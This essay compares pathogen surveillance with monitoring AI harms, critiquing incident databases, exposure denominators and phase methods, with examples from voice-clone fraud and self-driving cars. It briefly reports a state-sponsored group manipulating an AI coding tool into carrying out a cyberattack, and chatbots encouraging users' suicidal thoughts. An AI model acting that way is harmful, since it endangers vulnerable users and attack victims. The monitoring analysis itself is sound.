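# Disease surveillance under rapid pathogen evolution as a precedent for monitoring AI risk

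## How pathogens change and what disease surveillance is for

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on a health threat to decide how to respond. Doctors report cases, laboratories test patient samples, and health agencies use the results to choose vaccines, warn hospitals or trace an outbreak to its source. This work is harder because pathogens (the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease) change from year to year. Influenza viruses, drug-resistant bacteria and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, all change too fast for anyone to build up a long series of data on them. Epidemiologists still track them, and people who monitor the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how much of that practice they can use.

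### Mutation, selection and lineages

A virus multiplies inside a host's cells, where enzymes copy its genetic material. A mutation is a change in that material, usually a copying error. *Evolutionary History and Phylodynamics of Influenza A and B Neuraminidase (NA) Genes* reports that influenza viruses mutate around once per genome per replication, so a newly made virus typically differs somewhere from its parent. RNA viruses, including influenza, often mutate a million times faster than vertebrates, according to *Strength and tempo of selection revealed in viral gene genealogies*.

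Most of these changes have little or no effect on how a virus behaves, according to *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants* from the World Health Organization (WHO). Selection makes a few of them matter. Suppose most people in a city carry antibodies against last winter's flu virus. A mutant that those antibodies bind poorly can infect people who are immune to its relatives, and after enough rounds of infection its descendants outnumber the rest. *Advantages of Broad-Spectrum Influenza mRNA Vaccines and Their Impact on Pulmonary Influenza* explains that new strains arise at random and that the population's existing immunity determines which of them spread.

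A lineage is a group of viruses descended from one ancestor. Laboratories identify lineages from genetic sequences. Influenza B, for instance, split into two lineages, Yamagata and Victoria, which circulated together from at least 1983 (*Cell-Adapted Mutations and Antigenic Diversity of Influenza B Viruses in Missouri*). A variant is a lineage whose genetic changes distinguish it from lineages already circulating. Alpha, Delta and Omicron are variants of SARS-CoV-2.

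### Drift and shift

Antibodies recognise a flu virus by two proteins on its surface, haemagglutinin (HA) and neuraminidase (NA). *How Flu Viruses Can Change*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes two ways these proteins change.

Antigenic drift is the build-up of small mutations in the genes for HA and NA. At first, existing antibodies still work against the changed virus because it is similar to its predecessors, which immunologists call cross-protection. After many small changes, or occasionally a single one in an important spot, the antibodies bind badly or not at all, and people who were immune can fall ill again. *An Antigenic Thrift-Based Approach to Influenza Vaccine Design* reports that when ferrets not previously exposed to influenza were vaccinated with one historical strain, their blood serum tended to neutralise only viruses from around the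 same time.

Antigenic shift is abrupt. The influenza genome comes in separate segments, and when two strains infect the same host, their offspring can carry segments from both, a process that *Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K* describes as reassortment. The new strain can have a surface protein that almost nobody's immune system has encountered. In the spring of 2009, an H1N1 virus with genes from North American pig, Eurasian pig, human and bird flu viruses began to infect people and caused a pandemic.

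Drift causes harm every year. Seasonal flu infects around 15% of the world's population and kills between 290,000 and 650,000 people annually, according to estimates in *A Bayesian approach to incorporate structural data into the mapping of genotype*. Shift is rare, and the CDC counts four flu pandemics in about a century, beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. These are too few and too unevenly spaced to give a usable rate. A strain that disappears may also return, as H1N1 did in 1977 after it stopped circulating in people in 1957. A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that next winter's flu will differ a little from this winter's, but can say almost nothing about when the next pandemic will start.

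### Why a long record loses value

More data normally gives a better estimate, provided the thing being measured doesn't change. *Replacement dynamics and the pathogenesis of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants* (Ward, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) studied a virus that did change. It linked contact-tracing, testing and hospital records in England from March 2020 to March 2022 to work out how each COVID-19 variant behaved. Four times in about fifteen months, a new variant displaced the previous one.

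| Variant | Dominant in England | Mean days from infection to symptoms | Mean days from infection to hospital | Mean days from hospital to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | end of 2020 | 4.19 | 11.31 | 14.31 |
| Delta | by July 2021 | 3.87 | 10.36 | 12.81 |
| Omicron BA.1 | December 2021 | 3.67 | 11.54 | 16.02 |
| Omicron BA.2 | March 2022 | 3.48 | too few cases | too few cases |

The delays changed by one to three days, but the risk of death changed much more. Among unvaccinated people who developed symptoms on the day of exposure, the modelled risk of death was 1.07% for Alpha, 1.76% for Delta and 0.42% for BA.1. A hospital planner who still used the Delta figure in January 2022 would have expected about four times too many deaths in that group. Underestimating the risk does more harm. Alpha carried a 73% higher hazard of death than the virus it replaced, so even with good records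 from the summer of 2020, a planner would have prepared for too few deaths.

The precise estimate of death risk also came late. It is based on almost 4.4 million people, which is about as good as such data get, but the paper appeared in December 2022, nine months after BA.2 became dominant. BA.4 and BA.5 had since followed it.

The old numbers were still useful because they followed a pattern that an analyst can apply to a new variant. Each variant that took over had a shorter incubation period than the one it displaced, while Delta and its sub-lineage Delta Plus, which circulated together, had almost identical ones. Knowledge of how pathogens replace one another seems to stay useful longer than the figures for any particular pathogen, which go out of date quickly.

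Surveillance copes with rapid evolution by sampling often. An international network of laboratories collects flu viruses so that experts can review the vaccine twice a year. Fast detection matters as much as frequent sampling. Laboratories detected Alpha in November 2020 in a sample from 20 September. Omicron was reported to WHO ten days after the South African specimens were collected. That speed mattered because its BA.1 lineage was dominant in England the following month.

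Epidemiologists also use proxies, which are faster or cheaper substitutes for a full measurement. Alpha lacked a small piece of the gene for its spike protein, and one part of a standard PCR test was designed to detect that piece. When that part failed and the others came back positive, the laboratory could tell that the sample was probably Alpha without sequencing the whole genome.

Surveillance agencies also make judgments that they expect to revise. WHO began sorting variants by level of concern in late 2020 and rewrote its working definitions in March 2023. An agency that works like this will sometimes be wrong in public, but waiting for figures like those in the table would mean waiting until the epidemic had ended.

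### Models, evaluations and incidents

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or actions. Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, general-purpose models have reached billions of users. Monitors learn about these models mainly from capability evaluations and AI incidents. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful tasks, and a developer can run it before release. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news reports, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Some incidents are malfunctions, and others are misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm deliberately.

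Large developers release new or updated models every few months. An evaluation measures one model on the day of the test, and an incident involves whichever model the person was using. A careful study of how often chatbots gave dangerous advice two years ago is therefore out of date in the same way as a table of Delta's fatality risk was in January 2022, when Omicron was replacing Delta.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly compares AI systems to pathogens. It argues that in both cases the size of the exposed population is unknown, people's contact with them is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. The argument is more modest than it first sounds, and stronger, because these are similarities in measurement that hold whether or not AI models resemble viruses in any other respect.

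### Three ways to draw the comparison

Calling AI a pathogen leaves open what to monitor, and that choice determines what data to collect. The pathogen could be the model, or it could be a technique of misuse, such as a particular kind of scam, that criminals copy from one another and adapt. A monitor could also set the cause aside and treat a type of harm, such as money lost to impersonators, as the disease.

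*Small models, big threats* (2026) outlines a form of voice-cloning fraud in which an attacker gathers recordings of someone from social media and adapts an audio model until it can read out a text in nearly the same voice. The attacker can then use the voice to fake a kidnapping, as in the case Arshad (2026) reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*.

Someone who treats the model as the pathogen studies how good the voice-cloning software's copies are, how much computing power it needs and how many people have it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played recordings to listeners, who took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. The listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Small models, big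 threats* includes a simulation of a fully automated call, in which a language model writes the replies and an audio model speaks them in real time, and classes it among the harms that need little computing power. A monitor who watched only the largest models would miss it. But measurements of software go out of date with the next release, and they don't show whether anyone has lost money.

If a scam technique is treated as the pathogen, a monitor would want to know its script, including whom the caller imitates, what the emergency is, and how the victim is supposed to pay. SecureWorld's *FBI*, a news summary of the bureau's fraud figures for 2025, describes "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. They cost victims more than $5 million that year. Callers who once posed mainly as grandchildren now also pose as other relatives and as friends. This looks a lot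 like drift, because a small change to an old trick exposes people who had not been at risk. Adding a cloned voice to the old telephone con was closer to shift, since it combined two things that already existed separately.

The analogy is loose, but it points to the right defence. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, one participant described fake family-emergency calls to older acquaintances. The participant's family then agreed on code words. A code word works however well a program clones a voice, but it fails when the caller doesn't pretend to be a relative. Only someone collecting scam scripts would notice that callers had switched to a different story. Police already track new variants of ransomware, the malicious software that blocks a computer system until the owner pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints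 to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 63 new variants for the year.

Treating the harm as the disease means counting victims and dollars, whatever tool the criminal used. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, does this. It put reported losses to imposter scams in 2025 at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the figure for 2020 (FTC, 2026). *Robocalls* (2026) reports that the FTC's total for telephone fraud alone was $1.1 billion, with a median loss of $1,835. The FBI also sorts complaints by type of crime and uses "AI related" only as an extra label. Counts like these remain usable whichever AI model criminals use, but they are slow to show anything new. If losses to distress scams doubled, the extra $5 million would raise the FTC's imposter total by about 0.14%, which is too little to notice. The counts also don't show what caused a change.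 Complaints to the FBI about criminals posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025. Cloned voices may have contributed, but so may cheap machine-written text, busier call centres, or a greater readiness to complain.

Mixing the three causes confusion. A survey by the security company McAfee found that 25% of US adults had encountered an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. That figure and the $5 million in reported losses can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the survey counted people who had encountered the technique or knew someone who had, and the FBI counted money that victims reported losing. Mengesha and colleagues accept that one harm can raise several valid monitoring questions, and ask only that the analyst write down which one is under study. That seems correct. A company deciding whether to release a voice model needs the listening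 tests, and the loss totals would help it little. A bank that wants to warn its customers would find the scripts more useful than either.

### A test for transfer

Methods that work on viruses do not necessarily work on software. Each practice in disease surveillance works because certain conditions hold, which epidemiologists rarely state because they hold so often in medicine. Deciding whether a practice transfers requires identifying those conditions first and then checking whether AI monitoring meets them.

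The PCR signal for Alpha worked because laboratories were already running the test on enormous numbers of people for another reason, because Alpha's missing piece of gene reliably made one part of the test fail, and because full sequencing of some samples let scientists check how well that failure identified the variant. The nearest equivalent for voice-clone fraud is probably the victim's own statement that AI was involved. Surveys can collect these statements in bulk. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 US adults, who said that 12% of the scams that hit their households in 2025 included AI or a deepfake, an artificial imitation of a real person's face or voice. But Gallup warns that victims may not be able to tell, and the listening tests by Barrington and colleagues support this. No one routinely checks recordings of the calls to find out how often victims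 are right. The 12% is therefore a much weaker proxy than the failed gene target, and a rise next year could mean more cloned voices or just more talk about them.

The same test can give different answers for different kinds of AI. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage each year, and penalises those that do not. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check what the AI Incident Database alone would have shown. California registered at least one collision in every month between January 2019 and February 2025, but the database had no incidents for 54% of those months. When the researchers classified the level of risk each month using each source separately, the results agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% by chance. News reports were therefore a very poor substitute for compulsory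 ones. Self-driving cars also have known operators, so regulators knew which company to contact after a fatal crash in 2018, and Uber suspended its whole programme.

Deepfakes offer none of this. Their makers are often anonymous, no law obliges anyone to report them, and nobody can recall software that strangers have copied thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate how widely the tools had spread from the number of users who had bookmarked them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fraud with cloned voices is similarly hard to track. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that embarrassment keeps victims from reporting it, and Gallup found that only 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement.

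When one practice fails the test, a related one may still pass. Compulsory reporting doesn't work on anonymous fraudsters because no one can identify them to compel them, but a survey needs only a random sample of the public. Gallup's survey estimated that Americans lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the $16 billion that people had reported to the FTC.

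## Deciding what to count and what to divide it by

Gallup's estimate of scam losses and the total that victims reported differ mainly because they count different things. Epidemiologists try to settle what to count before they collect data by writing a case definition, a rule for which events count as a case. WHO's definition of influenza-like illness requires a measured fever of at least 38°C and a cough, with onset in the past ten days. It requires no laboratory test, so a village clinic and a city hospital can apply it the same way. It also includes many people with other viruses and misses people who have flu without a fever. Epidemiologists can tolerate both errors as long as they stay about the same size, because they are mostly looking for changes.

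When the definition of a case changes, counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. On 12 February 2020, officials in the Chinese province of Hubei began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed with COVID-19 from symptoms and chest scans, without a positive laboratory test. Hubei reported nearly 15,000 new cases for that day, and more than 13,000 of them were counted because of the new definition.

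A count also needs to be divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, to give a rate. Exposure can be measured in people, miles or conversations, for example. Suppose a chatbot harms 10 of its 1,000 users in one year and 20 of its 4,000 users in the next. The count doubles, but the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

Self-driving cars in the United States show the same pattern. The road-safety regulator requires companies to report a crash that caused certain kinds of damage or injury if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it. Mengesha and colleagues divided those reports by an estimate of the miles driven.

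| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. It is based on milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, scaled up using a rough guess at Waymo's share of all driverless miles. But the estimate would have to be more than 70% too high for the fall in the rate to disappear.

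### Two collections of news reports

Few AI harms have a regulator that collects reports in this way, so researchers mostly rely on two public databases built from the news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group them into incidents. The AIID counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people had sent in 4,932, so the database's contents depend a lot on what a fairly small group reads. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that 148 new entries between May and July 2026 took the numbering to 1,618.

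The other database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A language model sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated material. The software works in four-day windows, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for months can enter the monitor many times.

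In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The two probably draw on much the same news, so a good part of the sixfold difference in incidents comes from how each one finds and groups stories. To address this, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checks whether each OECD report describes actual harm and then merges duplicates across three databases, which leaves 1,901 incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) instead pools 9,705 news articles from three datasets that define harm and incident differently. That is reasonable for studying how organisations respond to failures, but the total is not a count of events.

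Trends in these databases are just as easy to misread. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AIID incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither measures the rate of harm. The OECD's share would fall if newspapers printed twice as many articles about AI investment, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, so earlier totals change.

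### Turning counts into phases

In early 2026 a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported the claim as a study's finding. Abraham and colleagues use this example to show how much the public wants someone to declare what stage an AI harm has reached, and they propose a more careful way to do so.

One proposal for tracking AI harms divides them into phases, an idea taken from epidemic control. A harm begins with *no evidenced occurrence*, which may only mean that nobody has looked for it. It becomes a *rare occurrence* when a few incidents are found, and enters *rapid expansion* when incidents grow faster than AI use. If the rate then settles at a high level without effective controls, the harm is *endemic and unmitigated*. Controls can bring it down to *endemic and mitigated*, and eventually to *rare and mitigated*. Each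 phase calls for a different response, from monitoring at the start to compulsory reporting and audits later.

To place a harm in a phase, the researchers correct the raw count in three ways. They raise the figures for recent months to allow for incidents not yet reported. They divide by exposure. Then they use Google searches as a measure of public attention and estimate how many incidents that attention would account for. Fixed rules assign each month a phase based on how the result compares with its long-run average and whether it has been rising over the previous three months.

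The team tried this on 75 self-driving-car incidents from the AIID, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared the results with California's compulsory collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

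Cohen's kappa puts the 15.3% agreement between the two sets of phases, and the 9.7% expected by chance, on a common scale. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that it could have been:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what luck would produce. Part of this dismal score follows from the rules themselves. In the 46 months (of 85) without AIID incidents, the rules returned *no evidenced occurrence*, a label that California's record never received. Those months could not match. In the other 39 the phases agreed about 13 times, which is better but still poor. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months and not 85, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.)

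Cruise's record shows how news reports can mislead about risk. The company suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But average risk measured from the AIID was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than before it, because journalists were writing about Cruise. Someone using only the AIID might have concluded that the suspension had increased risk.

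Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot do this job without experts. As a demonstration, they set aside incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervisors, and assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous over time, so that risk follows miles driven. They then read the remaining AIID reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the turning points. These choices are plausible, but the researchers did the reading themselves, in a paper that also analyses the California data. A panel that had never seen that data would be a much better test. The method also detects changes in the number of cars on the road, and it assumes that the cars have not become less safe.

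### The deepfake break of March 2022

There are no records of how much people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks, as a substitute when they studied 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning programs, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They then used a regression to predict the number of incidents in each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. An algorithm searched for dates when the actual numbers moved away from the prediction and stayed away.

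It found such a break in March 2022. Over the following 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean). The researchers declared deepfakes endemic and unmitigated. They say the break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

Roop and FaceFusion did not cause the break in March 2022, because neither program's repository existed yet. Ecosyste.ms, an index of GitHub data, shows that Roop's developer created its repository on 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, and that FaceFusion's followed on 17 August 2023. The paper's own appendix describes Roop as the tool that set off a viral explosion in 2023.

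The date of the break also moves when the researchers change their settings. It falls in February 2022 if stars lose their value faster, and in September 2021 in a check that kept the 24-month setting. A more sensitive search puts the main jump in January 2023, which fits the raw counts much better, since they stayed close to zero through 2022. All these versions show a quiet period followed by a busy one, which is the finding the researchers defend. But the regression already includes a curve over time, so a break in the residuals marks a departure from that curve and does not show that each use of a deepfake tool became more harmful.

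GitHub stars are a weak measure of use. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found that stars tend to go with real use, but it measured use by other programs, whereas people run face-swapping tools directly. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) cites research in which stars did not correlate highly with downloads or installations, and it describes people faking stars to promote their projects or spread malware. Even a genuine star doesn't show how many deepfakes someone made.

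The choice of denominator can determine the conclusion. Between February and September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series. But the corrected signal fell back almost to average because the number of stars, used as the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had eased or the denominator had just grown faster than the count.

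I would put even less weight on their finding that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced deepfake risk.

The comparison covers the three months before and the three months after the policy. The AIID was then recording about 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each period contains roughly one incident.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start with a monitoring question rather than a database. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" Its four parts are the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The risk event gives the case definition, and the subject and opportunity together define the exposure.

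The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available, which is ranked in tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as the crash reports. Tier 2 is a combination of several partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. Abstaining counts as a result, because a government can learn from it which data it lacks.

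Comparing the two periods gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

The main worked example covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates how many of these each year involve a chatbot that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID and found 2 matching reports in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The harm counts were 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

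Almost all of that jump comes from two entries. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The 2024 entries each describe one person's death. Because entries no longer represented the same unit, adding up their harms made no sense. The OECD monitor had a similar problem. It returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

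The researchers therefore treated the databases as a lower limit and built a tier 2 estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all US chatbot users gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

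The trend in harm per exposure is the growth of harm minus the growth of exposure, both in logarithms:

ln(4 / 2.4) − ln(12 / 4) = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59

A negative number means a falling rate, here from 60% of conversations to 33%. With exposure rising, the classification is *mitigating*, at medium confidence. The researchers also drew random values around each estimate to see how often the classification changed. After they adjusted for uncertainty about the direction of the trends, this gave 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

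The whole improvement comes from one company's measurements of its own products in the last five months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assume that rival chatbots improved at the same pace, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. If the rivals had stayed at 60%, the overall figure for 2025 would still have dropped to about 44%, so the conclusion that it fell looks fairly safe. But the average may hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots designed to agree with them. Harmful conversations also rose by 1.6 million that year, so "mitigating" seems a poor description.

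The method abstains on several other questions, including deepfake investment scams, cyberattacks on large financial firms and wrongful arrests after facial recognition. In one industry dataset, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, because attackers don't report them. Abraham and colleagues declared a phase for deepfakes based on GitHub stars. Given how much their result depends on that denominator, abstaining seems the better choice.

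People can still disagree about what counts when they work from a written definition. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge whether incidents matched two of their questions, the average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots. The language model agreed with the humans slightly better than they agreed with one another, but with only three or four raters per question, this comparison is a rough check.

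### Recording every recommendation

Incident databases have no denominator because they record only the occasions when something went wrong. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes recording the uneventful ones as well. When a doctor or loan officer consults an AI system, software would log the question, the answer and the reasoning, then check whether the expert followed or overrode the advice. It would also score each answer for risk, accuracy and fit with the institution's guidelines. After thousands of cases, the system could warn a doctor that colleagues had usually rejected similar advice.

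The paper follows the example of smoking research, which linked cigarettes to lung cancer long before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. Similarly, a hospital could learn which kinds of AI advice tend to fail without knowing how the model works internally. Tempest-Walters calls the accuracy and guideline scores "exposure variables". Here "exposure" means a risk factor, such as high blood pressure, rather than a denominator.

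The evidence so far is very limited. One eye specialist reviewed the software's summaries and scores for three cases that GPT-5 had answered, and agreed with 17 of 18 entries. Nine of those entries only tested whether the summaries were accurate. The other nine were scores, and the specialist agreed with eight of them. The paper reports this 89% agreement as an intraclass correlation of 0.89, but an intraclass correlation compares the differences between cases with the differences between raters, which a percentage of matches doesn't measure. All three cases also received the same accuracy score, so there were no differences in accuracy between cases to compare. The paper's examples of warnings drawn from hundreds or thousands of cases are hypothetical, and its contact address includes the name of the proposed product, Logia, which suggests a commercial interest.

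The idea still deserves a proper trial, because a complete log would supply both the count and the denominator. Experts have biases too, so an override isn't always a correction, and Tempest-Walters plans to check overrides against what later happened to the patient or the loan. The approach would do little about misuse, because a fraudster who clones a voice, for example, has no supervising expert to override the software.

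### When a new model makes a new harm possible

Case definitions describe harms that people have already seen. In February 2020, the US criteria for COVID-19 testing required recent travel to China or contact with a known case. A severely ill patient in California met neither condition, so doctors waited days for a test. The patient turned out to have the first known US infection without a traceable source. The criteria had delayed the discovery that the virus was spreading locally.

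AI monitors can make the same mistake by using too broad a definition. In their cyberattack question, Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by an attacker as "AI-enabled", and they assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on financial firms now qualify. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its AI coding tool, into carrying out a large attack with very little human help. Under the broad definition, this attack counts the same as a fraudulent email polished by a chatbot, so a chart of the totals would show nothing unusual.

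A monitor could create a separate category for attacks that an AI system carries out mostly by itself. But a new category can't have a trajectory until it has data from a second period. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". Widening an existing category avoids the wait but repeats Hubei's problem, because nobody can tell how much of the next rise comes from the wider definition.

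The usual remedy is to run the old and new definitions side by side for a while and recount old records under the new one. AI monitors have an advantage in recounting, because a hospital can rarely go back and test last year's patients. The AIID keeps its reports, and the language model that Mengesha and colleagues used can reread the reports on about 1,400 incidents whenever the question changes, though it can only find details that journalists wrote down.

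The same software lists partial matches, such as an adult's death when the question asks about teenagers, and these may give an earlier hint. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of them as a sign that the question is too narrow. If the number grows after a new model comes out, the harm may now fall outside the definition, and someone should read those reports before the next count.

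## Choosing where to sample and how much

No health agency can test everyone, so each has to choose where to look. Many use sentinel sites, which are clinics, laboratories or other places that regularly take samples to represent a larger population. Staff at a sentinel clinic swab patients who come in with a fever and cough, so they can detect a new variant while it is causing mostly mild illness. They miss everyone who has no symptoms or stays at home. Hospitals miss even more infections because most infected people never need hospital care, but doctors there can record how ill each patient becomes.

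Airports offer an early look at what is spreading abroad. The CDC asks international travellers arriving in the United States to volunteer a nasal swab, and it also tests wastewater from aircraft. Each swab comes with a travel history, but only some travellers agree to be swabbed. Aircraft wastewater covers everyone who used the toilet, including passengers who would have refused a swab, but nobody can trace it to a person. Some airport samples combine waste from several planes, so they can't be traced to a single flight either.

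Sewage sampling covers the most people and doesn't depend on anyone seeing a doctor, but it doesn't show how old or how ill those people are. Han, Toporowski and colleagues (2023), in *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs*, note that sequences from sewage are often of poor quality and mix several lineages, so laboratories need to know a variant's mutations before they can identify it. Many poorer countries also lack the central sewers this method relies on.

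### The arithmetic of a first find

Suppose a variant causes a share *p* of infections, and a laboratory sequences *n* samples chosen at random. Each sample has a chance of 1 − *p* of being something else, so the chance that all of them miss the variant is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one find is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a variant makes up a proportion *p* of infections, the probability of finding it at least once in *n* sequences is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* shows that a laboratory needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) sequences to be 95% sure of finding the variant.

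| Variant's share of infections | Sequences needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a variant that causes a share *p* of infections, a laboratory needs to sequence about 3/*p* random samples. The size of the country hardly matters, so Luxembourg needs about as many samples as Brazil. Conversely, a laboratory that doesn't find a variant in 299 random samples can be 95% confident that the variant causes less than 1% of infections.

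Brito, Semenova and colleagues (2022), in *Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance*, arrive at much the same figure, 300 genomes a week to detect a variant that causes 1% of infections. They also show that many countries fell far short of it. In weeks when low-income countries sequenced any genomes, they averaged about ten each, which gives only a 40% chance of detecting a variant that already causes 5% of infections.

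Sequencing a variant is of no use until someone reports the result. If a variant's cases double every week and results take three weeks, 100 cases on the day of the swab become 800 by the day of the report. Cutting the turnaround to one week avoids two of those doublings. To gain the same two weeks by sequencing more, a laboratory would have to detect the variant at a quarter of the prevalence, which takes about four times as many sequences.

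Brito and colleagues tested combinations of volume and speed on records from Denmark, which sequenced an unusually large share of its cases. They reduced the data to between 0.05% and 5% of cases, added delays of 7 to 35 days, and counted how often at least one genome of a lineage was available before the lineage reached 100 cases. With 5% of cases and a seven-day delay, one always was. With 0.05% of cases, one was available 4% of the time with a seven-day delay and 2% of the time with a 35-day delay.

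From these runs they proposed a benchmark for countries of sequencing 0.5% of cases and submitting the results within 21 days, which gives a 34% chance of finding a lineage before it reaches 100 cases. Even with instant results, the formula gives only 39%, because each of the 100 cases has a 0.5% chance of being sequenced. The benchmark is a compromise with what countries can manage, and many did not meet it. In the first two years of the pandemic, 78% of high-income countries sequenced more than 0.5% of their cases, compared with 42% of other countries. Only about 25% of genomes from high-income countries, and 5% of those from other countries, reached the shared database within 21 days.

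### Too few tests to sequence

All of this assumes that the samples come from infected people at random. But laboratories can sequence only the samples that clinics send them, and those come only from people who got a test. Between January 2020 and March 2022, low- and middle-income countries averaged 27 tests per 100,000 people a day, while high-income countries averaged more than 800.

At 27 tests per 100,000 people per day, a city of one million runs 270 tests a day. If 10% to 20% of them are positive, as Han and colleagues assume, the city has roughly 190 to 380 positive samples a week. A laboratory would have to sequence nearly all of them for a 95% chance of finding a variant that makes up 1% of cases, and even then the samples would mostly come from people who live near a clinic that still had tests.

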